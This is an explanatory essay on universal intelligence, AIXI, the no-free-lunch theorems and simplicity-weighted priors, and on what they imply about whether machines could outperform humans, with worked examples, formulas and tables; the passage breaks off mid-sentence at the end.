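# Universal intelligence, realistic environments and the possibility of AI that outperforms humans

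## What universal intelligence measures, and what it means to outperform humans

Universal intelligence is a score for comparing decision-makers, including people and computer programs, by how well they do across an enormous range of tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in the mid-2000s as a mathematical definition of intelligence in general. Other researchers have proved theorems that seem to leave little room for general intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method does better than any other on average if every possible problem counts equally, and other theorems show that every decision-maker does badly at some tasks. Some people conclude that no machine could surpass humans in general. But do these theorems show that no algorithm can beat humans across the tasks humans face?

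The dispute became public in December 2025. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said on a webcast that human generality is an illusion and that there are "lots of mathematical arguments" for this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree but held that brains are still extremely general. It is hard to say who is right without first deciding which tasks "general" covers and how to combine performance on different tasks.

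### Agents, environments and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from a coin game in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

The player is the agent, a rule for choosing an action given everything observed so far. A person guessing by instinct and a program both count as agents. The environment is whatever receives the guess and returns an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing). It includes the task, so if the host paid for wrong guesses, the environment would be different even with the same two coins. Legg and Hutter use rewards to set goals for agents that may not understand language, as a trainer does with a dog.

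With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and the best rule is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. A player who always guesses one then earns an average of 18 cents a round, while a player who keeps count and changes her guess ends up averaging close to 81 cents. On fair coins, the player who keeps count does slightly worse, because she will sometimes change her guess after a chance run of heads.

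Which player is better depends on the coins they face. The environment class is the set of coin pairs used to compare them, and the weighting is how much each pair counts towards a player's score. The stubborn player wins if the class contains only fair coins, but the counting player wins if it also includes bent coins with a reasonable weight.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter begin from a sentence that they distil from psychologists' definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns it into a number:

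$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the environment class. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over chance events, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of weight times average total reward over every environment in the class.

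Legg and Hutter include every computable environment whose rewards sum to at most 1. The limit prevents any environment from outweighing the others simply by giving larger rewards. An environment is computable if a computer program could work out its probabilities. It can still involve chance, since a short program can state the odds of a coin toss even though no program can predict a particular run of tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could run a test in them, and because most would have little structure for an agent to learn. They also note that standard physics contains no law known to be incomputable. If that is right, the class includes every environment humans will ever face, as well as infinitely many that nobody will meet.

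In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) point out that environments can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity, and a weight of zero would leave every environment out of the score. Some environments must therefore count more than others, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They draw on a kind of question that appears in IQ tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. People prefer the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter want a score that rewards agents, at least on average, for doing the same.

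The formula measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a given reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. For an environment, $K(\mu)$ is the number of bits in its shortest description, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The lengths vary somewhat with the reference machine, so the scores vary too.

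Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a more general version in which the weights can be any positive values that sum to at most 1. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) also writes the formula with general weights, and points out that adding performances in different environments into one number assumes they are commensurable. Someone who thinks that skill at chess and skill at comforting a friend cannot be measured on one scale will reject the sum whatever the weights are.

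An agent can beat everybody at chess and still have almost no universal intelligence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. They do not know how high humans would score. A human should spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might already score higher. Nobody can measure the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

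### How the weighting decides a comparison

Suppose we compare two agents, A and B, on a class of just two environments, one of complexity 3 and one of complexity 5. The environments' weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$.

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler environment (complexity 3) | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| More complex environment (complexity 5) | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
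| Score with these weights | | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| Score if each environment counts once | | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and B scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.094, so A leads. If the two environments have equal weight, B leads by 1.5 to 1.1. The ranking changes between the two bottom rows because the weights change, while the agents' abilities stay the same.

A is ahead by 0.4 in the simpler environment and behind by 0.8 in the more complex one, so A scores higher overall exactly when the simpler environment has more than twice the weight. Each bit of complexity halves the weight, so a one-bit gap would produce a tie, and with the two-bit gap in the table, A scores higher. Anyone who uses such a score to claim that one agent is more intelligent than another should explain where the weights came from.

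### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest universal intelligence, AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and gives simpler environments higher prior probability. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then considers the futures that could follow from each action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the remaining hypotheses. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because expected total reward already includes the later benefit of what it might learn from an unfamiliar action.

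AIXI has the maximum universal intelligence by construction, because the score and the agent use the same weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, notes that AIXI earns the highest average reward under those weights, but not the highest reward in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no particular knowledge of roads, and a system with plenty of knowledge about Earth would drive better. That system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

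AIXI is also incomputable. It would need the value of $K$ for every environment, and no program can supply that.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

The comparison between AIXI and the driving system uses "better" in two ways. One agent can outperform another by having a higher weighted average, as A does with the weights 1/8 and 1/32. Success in some environments then makes up for failure in others, to a degree that depends on the weights.

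Dominance is far more demanding. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and changing the weights would not alter that, because dominance does not depend on them. An agent that no other agent dominates is Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality is a weaker property than it sounds, because an agent that fails in all but one unusual environment still has it if no other agent can match it there.

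One agent may also outperform another only in the long run. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 rounds, the first has earned 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at round 640, and by round 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Theorists who study asymptotic optimality ask whether an agent's results eventually approach the best possible. An agent can pass that test even if its early mistakes are disastrous for the people affected by them.

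Proving that machines cannot outperform humans in one of these senses does not prove it for the others. Even if no machine can dominate humans over all computable environments, a machine might still have a higher weighted average than humans over that class, and might also dominate them over a smaller class, such as the human environments (the tasks and situations that people face or care about).

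Most people who discuss superintelligence have the human environments in mind. Genewein and colleagues use the word for AI that exceeds humans across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which excludes systems that excel at only one game or one scientific problem. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, so their definition does not require dominance. It does require much more than a higher average, which a machine could reach through huge leads on a few heavily weighted tasks. The machine must also beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An argument that no machine can meet this standard might not rule out a machine that outdoes a typical person at nearly everything.

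### Existence, construction and prediction

People often confuse three further questions: whether a better algorithm exists in the sense that a mathematical function exists, whether anyone could build it with finite time, memory and energy, and whether anyone will.

If a program could in principle reproduce a human's behaviour, then some algorithm has more universal intelligence than that human. Leike and Hutter show that no computable agent reaches AIXI's score, which is the maximum, but that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. One such agent is a lookup table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some number of rounds, chosen so that rewards after that point hardly count. The human is also a computable agent and so scores below the maximum, which means that a table covering enough rounds scores higher than the human. This comparison covers all computable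 environments, with more weight on simple ones, and does not establish that the same table would do better at the things people care about.

Nobody could build such a table. If the environment can return ten different signals in each round, there are $10^{100}$ possible histories of 100 rounds, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, and no general procedure exists for filling in the entries. More practical approximations to AIXI exist, and in principle they improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. Existence proofs like the lookup table contribute almost nothing to working out what finite resources can achieve, which is a matter of engineering and the theory of efficient computation.

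A "no" to the existence question would also settle the other two, which is why impossibility theorems attract people who doubt that superintelligence is coming. Both questions stay open if the answer is "yes", and whether anyone will build a machine that outperforms humans then depends on money, data, hardware, research luck and what companies and governments decide to permit. Genewein and colleagues don't rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating over the coming years, or that fundamental shortcomings of today's methods will soon become apparent.

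## The argument from no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which count every possible problem equally, appear to show that all agents have the same average score. If so, no algorithm could do better than a human, and the answer to the existence question would be "no".

People can use no-free-lunch theorems to argue against superintelligence as follows. An agent that is generally more intelligent than another, and not just better at chess or chemistry, must do better on average across all possible problems. According to the theorems, no algorithm does better than any other on that average. So no agent can be generally more intelligent than another, and a machine that beats people at some tasks must lose to them at others by just as much. This also applies to algorithms that nobody has invented yet, so further research and faster computers can't change the conclusion.

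An obvious objection is that the problems people meet are not an even sample of all possible problems. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that an uneven sample might favour humans as easily as machines, so anyone who expects machines to outperform humans has to explain how the sample is uneven and why that favours machines.

### Prediction

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the theorem for prediction in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories, each a sequence of three tasty or not-tasty mornings. A guessing rule consists of one of two guesses for each of the seven records the person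 might have before breakfast (including the blank record on the first day), so there are 128 possible rules. Every rule gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. If the eight histories count equally, every rule is right half the time.

Wolpert's theorem concerns learning from examples, and a similar count proves a simple version of it. Suppose there are $N$ inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of $m$ of them. It then guesses the other $N-m$ labels. There are $2^{N-m}$ ways to fill in those labels, all of them consistent with everything the learner has seen, and the number that contradict exactly $k$ of its guesses is

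$$\binom{N-m}{k}$$

This expression is the same whatever the learner guesses. One way of filling in the labels makes every guess right, $N-m$ ways make exactly one guess wrong, and so on up to the single way that makes them all wrong. Right and wrong guesses balance, so the average error is one half. This holds for every set of labels the learner might have seen first, so the average error over all $2^N$ functions from inputs to labels is also one half.

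The proof leaves out the $m$ inputs the learner has already seen, on which a learner with a good memory would beat a forgetful one. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem may fail under other ways of scoring errors. Within those limits, the theorem also applies to choosing among learning methods. Researchers often do this by cross-validation, testing each method on data it has not seen and keeping the one that predicts best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that predicts worst, does just as well on average over all functions.

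### Eight functions

With three inputs and two labels there are eight functions, so we can check them all. We write each function as its three values in order, so 011 has the value 0 at the first input and 1 at the other two. Two learners each see the first two values and predict the third. One predicts that it will match the first value, and the other that it will match the second.

| Function | "Repeat the first value" | "Repeat the last value" |
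|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | right |
| 001 | wrong | wrong |
| 011 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | right |
| *Right on these four* | *2* | *3* |
| 010 | right | wrong |
| 100 | wrong | right |
| 101 | right | wrong |
| 110 | wrong | wrong |
| *Right on these four* | *2* | *1* |
| **Right on all eight** | **4** | **4** |

Both learners are right on four of the eight functions, as the theorem requires. In the upper four functions, the value never goes back from 1 to 0. These functions could record whether a light bulb has burnt out (1) or still works (0) on three successive nights. Here, repeating the last value is right three times out of four, and repeating the first value only twice. Repeating the last value also dominates on this class, since it does at least as well on each of the four functions. On the lower four functions, in which a burnt-out bulb works again, repeating the first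 value is right twice and repeating the last value only once.

We can now vary the weights. Let each of the four light-bulb functions have the weight $w/4$ and each of the others $(1-w)/4$. Repeating the first value then scores 1/2 whatever $w$ is. Repeating the last value scores

$$\frac{3w}{4} + \frac{1-w}{4} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{w}{2}$$

The two learners tie only at $w = 1/2$, where all eight functions have equal weight. Repeating the last value scores 0.7 if light-bulb functions have 90% of the weight and 0.3 if they have 10%, while the other learner scores 0.5 in both cases. Wolpert describes any algorithm's expected performance in the same way, as the match between how well it does on each function and how probable that function is. The score for universal intelligence also has this form, with environments in place of functions.

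### Search

Wolpert and William Macready published a second theorem, about search, in 1997. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give drug design as an example of a search problem: a chemist wants the mixture that gives patients the best chance of recovery, and every experiment is expensive. More generally, an unknown function assigns a value to each point in a finite set. The algorithm repeatedly picks a point it has not tried and observes its value. Its performance can be measured by any score that depends only on the values it found and the order in which it found them. If all functions count equally, every algorithm has the same average performance, whichever such score is used. On average, an algorithm that always moves towards higher values will find the maximum no sooner than one that always moves towards lower values.

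Suppose the goal is to find a 1 in as few tries as possible. An algorithm that starts at the first input succeeds on its first try on four of the eight functions, and so does an algorithm that starts at the third. On the four light-bulb functions, starting at the third input succeeds on the first try for three of them and starting at the first input for only one, because a bulb that burns out at any point is still dead on the last night.

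Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 when all search algorithms tie on a set of equally weighted functions. As Everitt and colleagues state the result, the algorithms tie under every score if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function with the same values in a different order. The light-bulb set contains 001 but not 010, so it is not closed. Igel and Toussaint extended the result to unequal weights in 2004, proving that all algorithms tie if and only if functions with the same values in a different order have equal weight. The function 000 can then have more weight than 001, but 001 and 010 must have equal weight.

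Few sets are closed under permutation. The eight functions fall into four groups according to how many 1s they contain: 000; 001, 010 and 100; 011, 101 and 110; and 111. A closed set must contain all of a group or none of it, so there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ nonempty closed sets among $2^8 - 1 = 255$ nonempty sets. With four inputs there are 31 among 65,535. These counts are limited evidence about real problems, because nobody chooses a set of problems at random from all possible sets. It is more informative to check whether the order of the values matters in a particular set. Temperatures at a weather station usually change gradually from hour to hour, and shuffling the hours would produce sequences that have never been recorded.

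Even when a set is not closed, the result guarantees only that the algorithms differ under some score. Everitt and colleagues note that the algorithms may still tie under a score that someone cares about.

Closure under permutation is also a condition that applies only to search, not to prediction. The set of functions 001, 010 and 100 is closed, but a learner that assumes exactly one 1 can always predict the third value from the first two. The set of 000 and 001 is not closed, but every learner that sees the first two values is right on exactly one of the two functions. All learners tie in this prediction task only if 0 and 1 have equal total weight as the next value, whatever the learner has already seen.

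### From algorithms to agents

Bruce Edmonds, a researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, used this reasoning to argue against universal intelligence. In *The social embedding of intelligence*, Edmonds (2008) argues that learning is an essential part of intelligence and that a universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter, who cite the chapter as a work of 2006, interpret this inference as resting on Wolpert's theorem. In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argue that no learning algorithm is better than any other over all situations, so a better one must use prior knowledge about a narrower class of situations. However clever an algorithm is, it will have "blind spots" where another, possibly simpler, algorithm does better. They conclude that general intelligence does not exist and that different intelligences suit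 different goals and environments.

They are right about the blind spots, at least on the theorem's assumptions. But a blind spot matters to the comparison with humans only if humans do better there and people care about the tasks in it. Even if a machine's lead over humans in some environments comes with an equal deficit in others, the deficit could lie entirely in environments that nobody will ever face. For example, an electrician can use the rule of repeating the last value, even though it would do badly in an environment where burnt-out bulbs start working again.

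The argument also counts against human superiority. If a tie over all possible problems means that no machine is more intelligent than a human, it also means that no human is more intelligent than a coin toss. Edmonds and Gershenson accept something close to this. They deny that intelligence is a scale with humans at the top and say, for example, that rats can be smarter than people at navigating mazes. Exempting humans from the theorems would avoid the tie with a coin toss, but the theorems then couldn't establish that humans and machines tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the theorems cover only rules that fix a conclusion for every set of data, and so may not cover human reasoning if part of it is irreducibly informal.

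Legg and Hutter reply to Edmonds that the theorem assumes equal weights, which universal intelligence does not use. They accept that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, but they knew of none.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proved a version of the theorem for agents in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). He replaces Legg and Hutter's environments with finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. The agent's action and the machine's current state determine the next state, an observation and a reward. Hibbard includes all machines whose number of states falls within some range, and gives equal weight to machines with the same number of states. The agent's score is the weighted average of its rewards over a limited number of steps. He also requires that a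 machine never return to a state it has already been in.

Every agent then has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5. The proof pairs each machine with another that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. This second machine also belongs to the class and has the same weight. The agent behaves identically in both machines until it reaches that state, because everything before it is the same, and it can never return to use what it learned there. Each possible reward is therefore equally common at every step across the class, whatever the agent does.

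The ban on returning to a state is essential. Suppose instead that each machine has a single state and two buttons, and that each button gives a reward of either 0 every time or 1 every time. There are four such machines. If they have equal weight, an agent that always presses the left button averages 0.5 a round. An agent that tries the left button once and switches to the right one if it gets 0 averages 0.75 from the second round onwards, because it then gets 0 only on the machine where both buttons give 0. Equal weights therefore make all agents tie only if past rewards are also useless as a guide to future ones.

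Hibbard thinks that the physical universe never repeats a state exactly, because of the second law of thermodynamics. His theorem still does not apply to humans, because it also requires environments to have equal weights. As he notes, people never meet exactly the same situation twice, but they learn by recognising new situations as similar to old ones. When environments are weighted equally, similarity does not help, because an environment's past behaviour carries no information about its future behaviour. Hibbard concludes, in the shorter version of the paper published in 2009, that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He uses the theorem to criticise equal weights, and he suggests a measure with better ones.

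### Richards and Yampolskiy

The neuroscientist Blake Richards made this argument in a 2022 interview. Asked about LeCun's view that nothing can be truly general across all domains, he agreed, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He said that no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all tasks, so if "AGI" means a system that is good at literally anything, mathematicians have already proved that it cannot exist.

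Richards himself acknowledged the main caveat, which is that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones for which nobody would want an AI, and that no such proof exists for the tasks people might care about. He did not rule out an intelligence somewhat more general than a human one. He still doubted that a single system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, design new materials and hold a conversation about the family, but he based this on experience with training neural networks. Skills transferred impressively to related tasks, but training within a domain still gave better results than training on everything. This evidence concerns the networks of 2022, so later networks could overturn it, unlike a theorem.

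Richards's version of the theorem also uses a stricter standard than superintelligence requires, because a superintelligence would have to outperform humans, not every other algorithm.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). He agrees that humans are not general intelligences but expects that machines could be. He claims that the no-free-lunch theorems would not apply to an AI that contains many algorithms and chooses among them.

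This is a mistake, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. Suppose a learner in the eight-function example uses the first two values to decide whether to repeat the first or the last. Whatever its rule, it makes one prediction for each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each pair has two possible continuations, and the prediction is right for one of them, so the learner is right on four of the eight functions, like every other learner. Wolpert illustrates the same point with two scientists who have the same set of favourite methods. One picks a method by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's whole procedure maps data to predictions, so the theorem applies to both and they tie.

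Yampolskiy does not need the exemption, because he also argues that an AI combining the skills that separate programs already had by 2020, such as translating between hundreds of languages and winning most games, would outperform any individual person on average. That could be true under many weightings of problems, but not if all possible problems are weighted equally. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who pointed out in 2019 that the theorem's "every possible problem" means a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks relevant to our universe do not fit.

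### The missing premise

If all functions from inputs to binary labels are equally likely, each label is like a coin toss. A learner has a 50% chance of predicting the next label however many it has seen, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally well on average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes this as a scenario in which learning is impossible, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite critics who made the same objection in 1995, before Wolpert's main paper on the theorem had appeared.

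Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool, not as a description of the world, and writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating it. He argues that showing the real distribution is uneven does not, by itself, justify any particular algorithm. In the light-bulb example, someone who knows only that $w$ is not 1/2 still can't tell whether to repeat the first value or the last. In a further theorem, Wolpert averages over all possible distributions as well as all functions, and the algorithms tie again. He concluded in his 1996 paper that anyone who uses a learning algorithm bears the burden of showing that the true distribution suits it.

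Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that anyone who says all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the uniform assumption, and that Wolpert has not done so. His further theorem treats all distributions evenly, but one can ask why they should count evenly, just as one can ask this about functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution from which the universe draws learning problems.

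Anyone who promises that a particular machine will outperform humans should explain why the world suits that machine, and Wolpert is right to ask for that explanation. The claim that no machine could ever outperform humans in general is about every algorithm, so it needs a premise that makes all algorithms perform equally or nearly equally well. Near-equal weights would be enough in the light-bulb example, since at $w = 0.51$ repeating the last value leads by only 0.505 to 0.5. But nobody has shown that the problems people face have near-equal weights.

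Everyday experience suggests that real-world labels are not set by coin tosses. If they were, a child who had burnt her hand on a stove would have no better idea than before of what would happen the next time she touched it. A thorough sceptic about induction can reply that past regularities prove nothing about tomorrow. But that sceptic has no more reason to expect people to do well tomorrow than machines, and so cannot claim that humans have an advantage.

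AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, replies that an AGI has to perform well only in our universe, whose laws provide a lot of structure. This removes an obstacle, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a machine that exploits the structure better than people do, and which weights should replace equal ones. On the second question, though, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias that would let one algorithm succeed in all interesting domains.

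## The reply that simple environments should count for more

Lattimore and Hutter have in mind a bias toward simplicity. Universal intelligence already gives simple environments more weight, so Legg and Hutter could reply to Edmonds that theorems about equal weights do not apply to their score. They left open whether a more general theorem might limit computable agents, and pointed out a strange consequence. If someone proved an upper limit on the scores of all feasible machines, and humans scored above it, humans would have to contain something incomputable that improves their performance, perhaps consciousness.

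Weighting environments unequally does not automatically favour some algorithms over others. Search algorithms still perform equally well on average, for example, whenever functions with the same values in a different order have equal weight. The reply therefore needs a proof that weighting by simplicity favours some algorithms. The advantage must also be large enough to matter, since a lead of one part in a trillion would be useless.

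### Breaking the tie

We can show how simplicity breaks the tie using the eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. Suppose a function is simpler the fewer times its value changes from one input to the next, and each change halves its weight, as each additional bit does in Legg and Hutter's formula. The table also has a column for the opposite assumption, that alternation is simple and each repetition halves the weight.

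| | Each change halves the weight | Each repetition halves the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 010, 101 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Score of "repeat the last value" | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Score of "repeat the first value" | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If sequences with more changes get less weight, the eight weights add up to 4.5. A learner that always repeats the last value is right on 000, 111, 011 and 100, whose weights add up to 3, so its score rises to 3/4.5, or 0.67. The score of a learner that always predicts the opposite of the last value falls to 0.33.

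If repetitions are penalised, repeating the last value becomes the bad rule. The arithmetic doesn't favour either column. Speakers of a language with a short word for "alternate" and a long one for "stay the same" would choose the right-hand column. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, because program lengths depend on the reference machine.

### How much a learner gains

Lattimore and Hutter proved that simplicity weights also break the tie in the general case. Their learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs, say ten, and predicts the rest. If every label it sees is 1, it predicts 1 for the others. The function that equals 1 everywhere has a short program however many inputs there are, so its weight stays above some fixed amount. A function that equals 1 everywhere except at one of the ten hidden inputs needs a program that locates the exception, so its weight shrinks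 towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With enough inputs, the learner's average error is therefore below one half.

The guaranteed error may be only slightly below 50%. If the all-ones function has 2% of the total weight, this argument guarantees an error of about 49%. Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result "extremely weak".

They obtain a much larger advantage by looking at structured problems one at a time instead of averaging over everything. Their classifier finds the simplest function that fits all the training examples and uses it to label the remaining inputs. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and the learner sees the labels of a small fraction $\theta$ of them, chosen at random. If the inputs themselves are simple to describe and $n$ is large, the proportion of mistakes on the rest is at most roughly

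$$\frac{2K(f)}{\theta n}$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the true function when the inputs are given. For a rule that takes 500 bits to describe, with a million inputs and a tenth of them labelled, the limit is 1%. The full version of the bound adds some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits for a natural reference machine, and these could raise the limit to about 2%. If coin tosses had set the labels, $K(f)$ would be about a million bits and the formula would give 20. Since no proportion can exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing.

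This theorem does not depend on how we weight the problems, so even someone who rejects simplicity weights must accept that the classifier does well on every sufficiently simple problem.

The random choice of training examples is essential. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, where the label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight inputs sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. A preference for simplicity can therefore mislead a person or a machine whose experience comes from only one part of the problem.

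Nobody can run this classifier exactly, because no program can compute the complexities it compares. Ordinary file compression gives rough estimates of them, and Lattimore and Hutter note that researchers have had some success with such approximations in related areas.

### How much a search gains

Everitt and colleagues proved that search algorithms no longer tie under simplicity weights if the set of points to search is large enough. Consider functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. When the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length describes the function, however many points there are. But there are not enough short programs to describe every position of the 1. With a million points, at least one position needs a program of 19 bits or more. For large enough sets, some functions with the same values in a different order must therefore have different weights,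 which breaks the tie. They showed that algorithms then differ even when the score is the number of tries needed to find the maximum.

But they also proved that, whatever the strategy, the average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points, because a function can be simple to describe and still be hard to search. A function with a single 1 among a million points takes about 20 bits to describe, plus a constant, whereas a random function with values of 0 and 1 takes about a million. Yet each failed try rules out only one point, so if all positions are equally likely, every algorithm needs about 500,000 tries on average to find the 1.

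These "needle-in-a-haystack" functions keep a fixed share of the total weight however large the set becomes. Suppose their share is 1% and an algorithm finds the maximum of every other function almost immediately. It still needs about 5,000 tries on average with a million points, and about 5 million with a billion. Everitt and colleagues describe the advantage over random search as a constant factor, but that factor can be large. In this example it could be around 100.

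Everitt and colleagues obtained a similar limit for computable algorithms under many other scores. Given any search program, a second short program can simulate it on every function and output the function on which the search program does worst. That function is therefore not much more complex than the search program and keeps some weight. For a search program of 100 bits, however, the weight is roughly $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. For this reason, they warn against making too much of the limit.

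The needle-in-a-haystack result restricts what a superintelligence could do. If one compound in a million cures a disease and failed trials give no hint about the others, a superintelligence has to test about half of them on average, and so do human chemists. It can do better only if it has some knowledge of which compounds are more promising. The restriction applies equally to humans, so it gives no reason to think that they would keep up with a superintelligence on problems where such knowledge exists.

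### Whether real data are simple

The guarantee for the simplest-fit classifier is useful only if the problems people face are simple enough. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) compressed real data to test whether those problems are, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Random data can rarely be compressed much, since at most one in 512 random bit strings has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. If real labels compress well, we can therefore rule out that they come from the uniform distribution in the no-free-lunch theorems.

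Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks as compressors. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a coding scheme gives short codes to the labels the network rates as likely. They included the size of the compressed network and of the code needed to unpack everything in the total. For most of the data tables they tried, this total was well below the size of a plain list of labels. They also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and rejected the uniform distribution with extremely high confidence.

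Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether different kinds of data are simple in the same way. They took tables on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels in the images are unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions about pictures were useless, but the networks still performed well. The researchers calculated how much error to expect if the networks' only advantage were a preference for simple functions, and found that this preference accounted for nearly all of their performance.

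Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. The researchers built number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the bias was stronger in its largest version than in a much smaller one. Training on human text might explain this, so Goldblum and colleagues ran a simpler test on untrained copies of the older GPT-2. Each copy generated ten symbols, and repetitive sequences appeared far more often than they would by chance.

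They also considered a practitioner who picks one of 100 million models by checking each on 20,000 examples. With probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new data of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Trying many models therefore carries little risk of picking one that did well only by luck. The calculation does not guarantee that any of the models is good, which again depends on whether some of them suit the data.

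These experiments are strong evidence against equal weights. Later models have not changed that, because the evidence concerns the data as much as the networks. The experiments are much weaker evidence for Legg and Hutter's particular weights, because data can be far from random even if each additional bit of complexity does not make a problem exactly half as common. People also tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than the world in general. This matters less if the question is about the tasks people care about.

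Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept most of this but ask Goldblum and colleagues a further question: "low complexity relative to what, and why"? They give an example in which an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the rule

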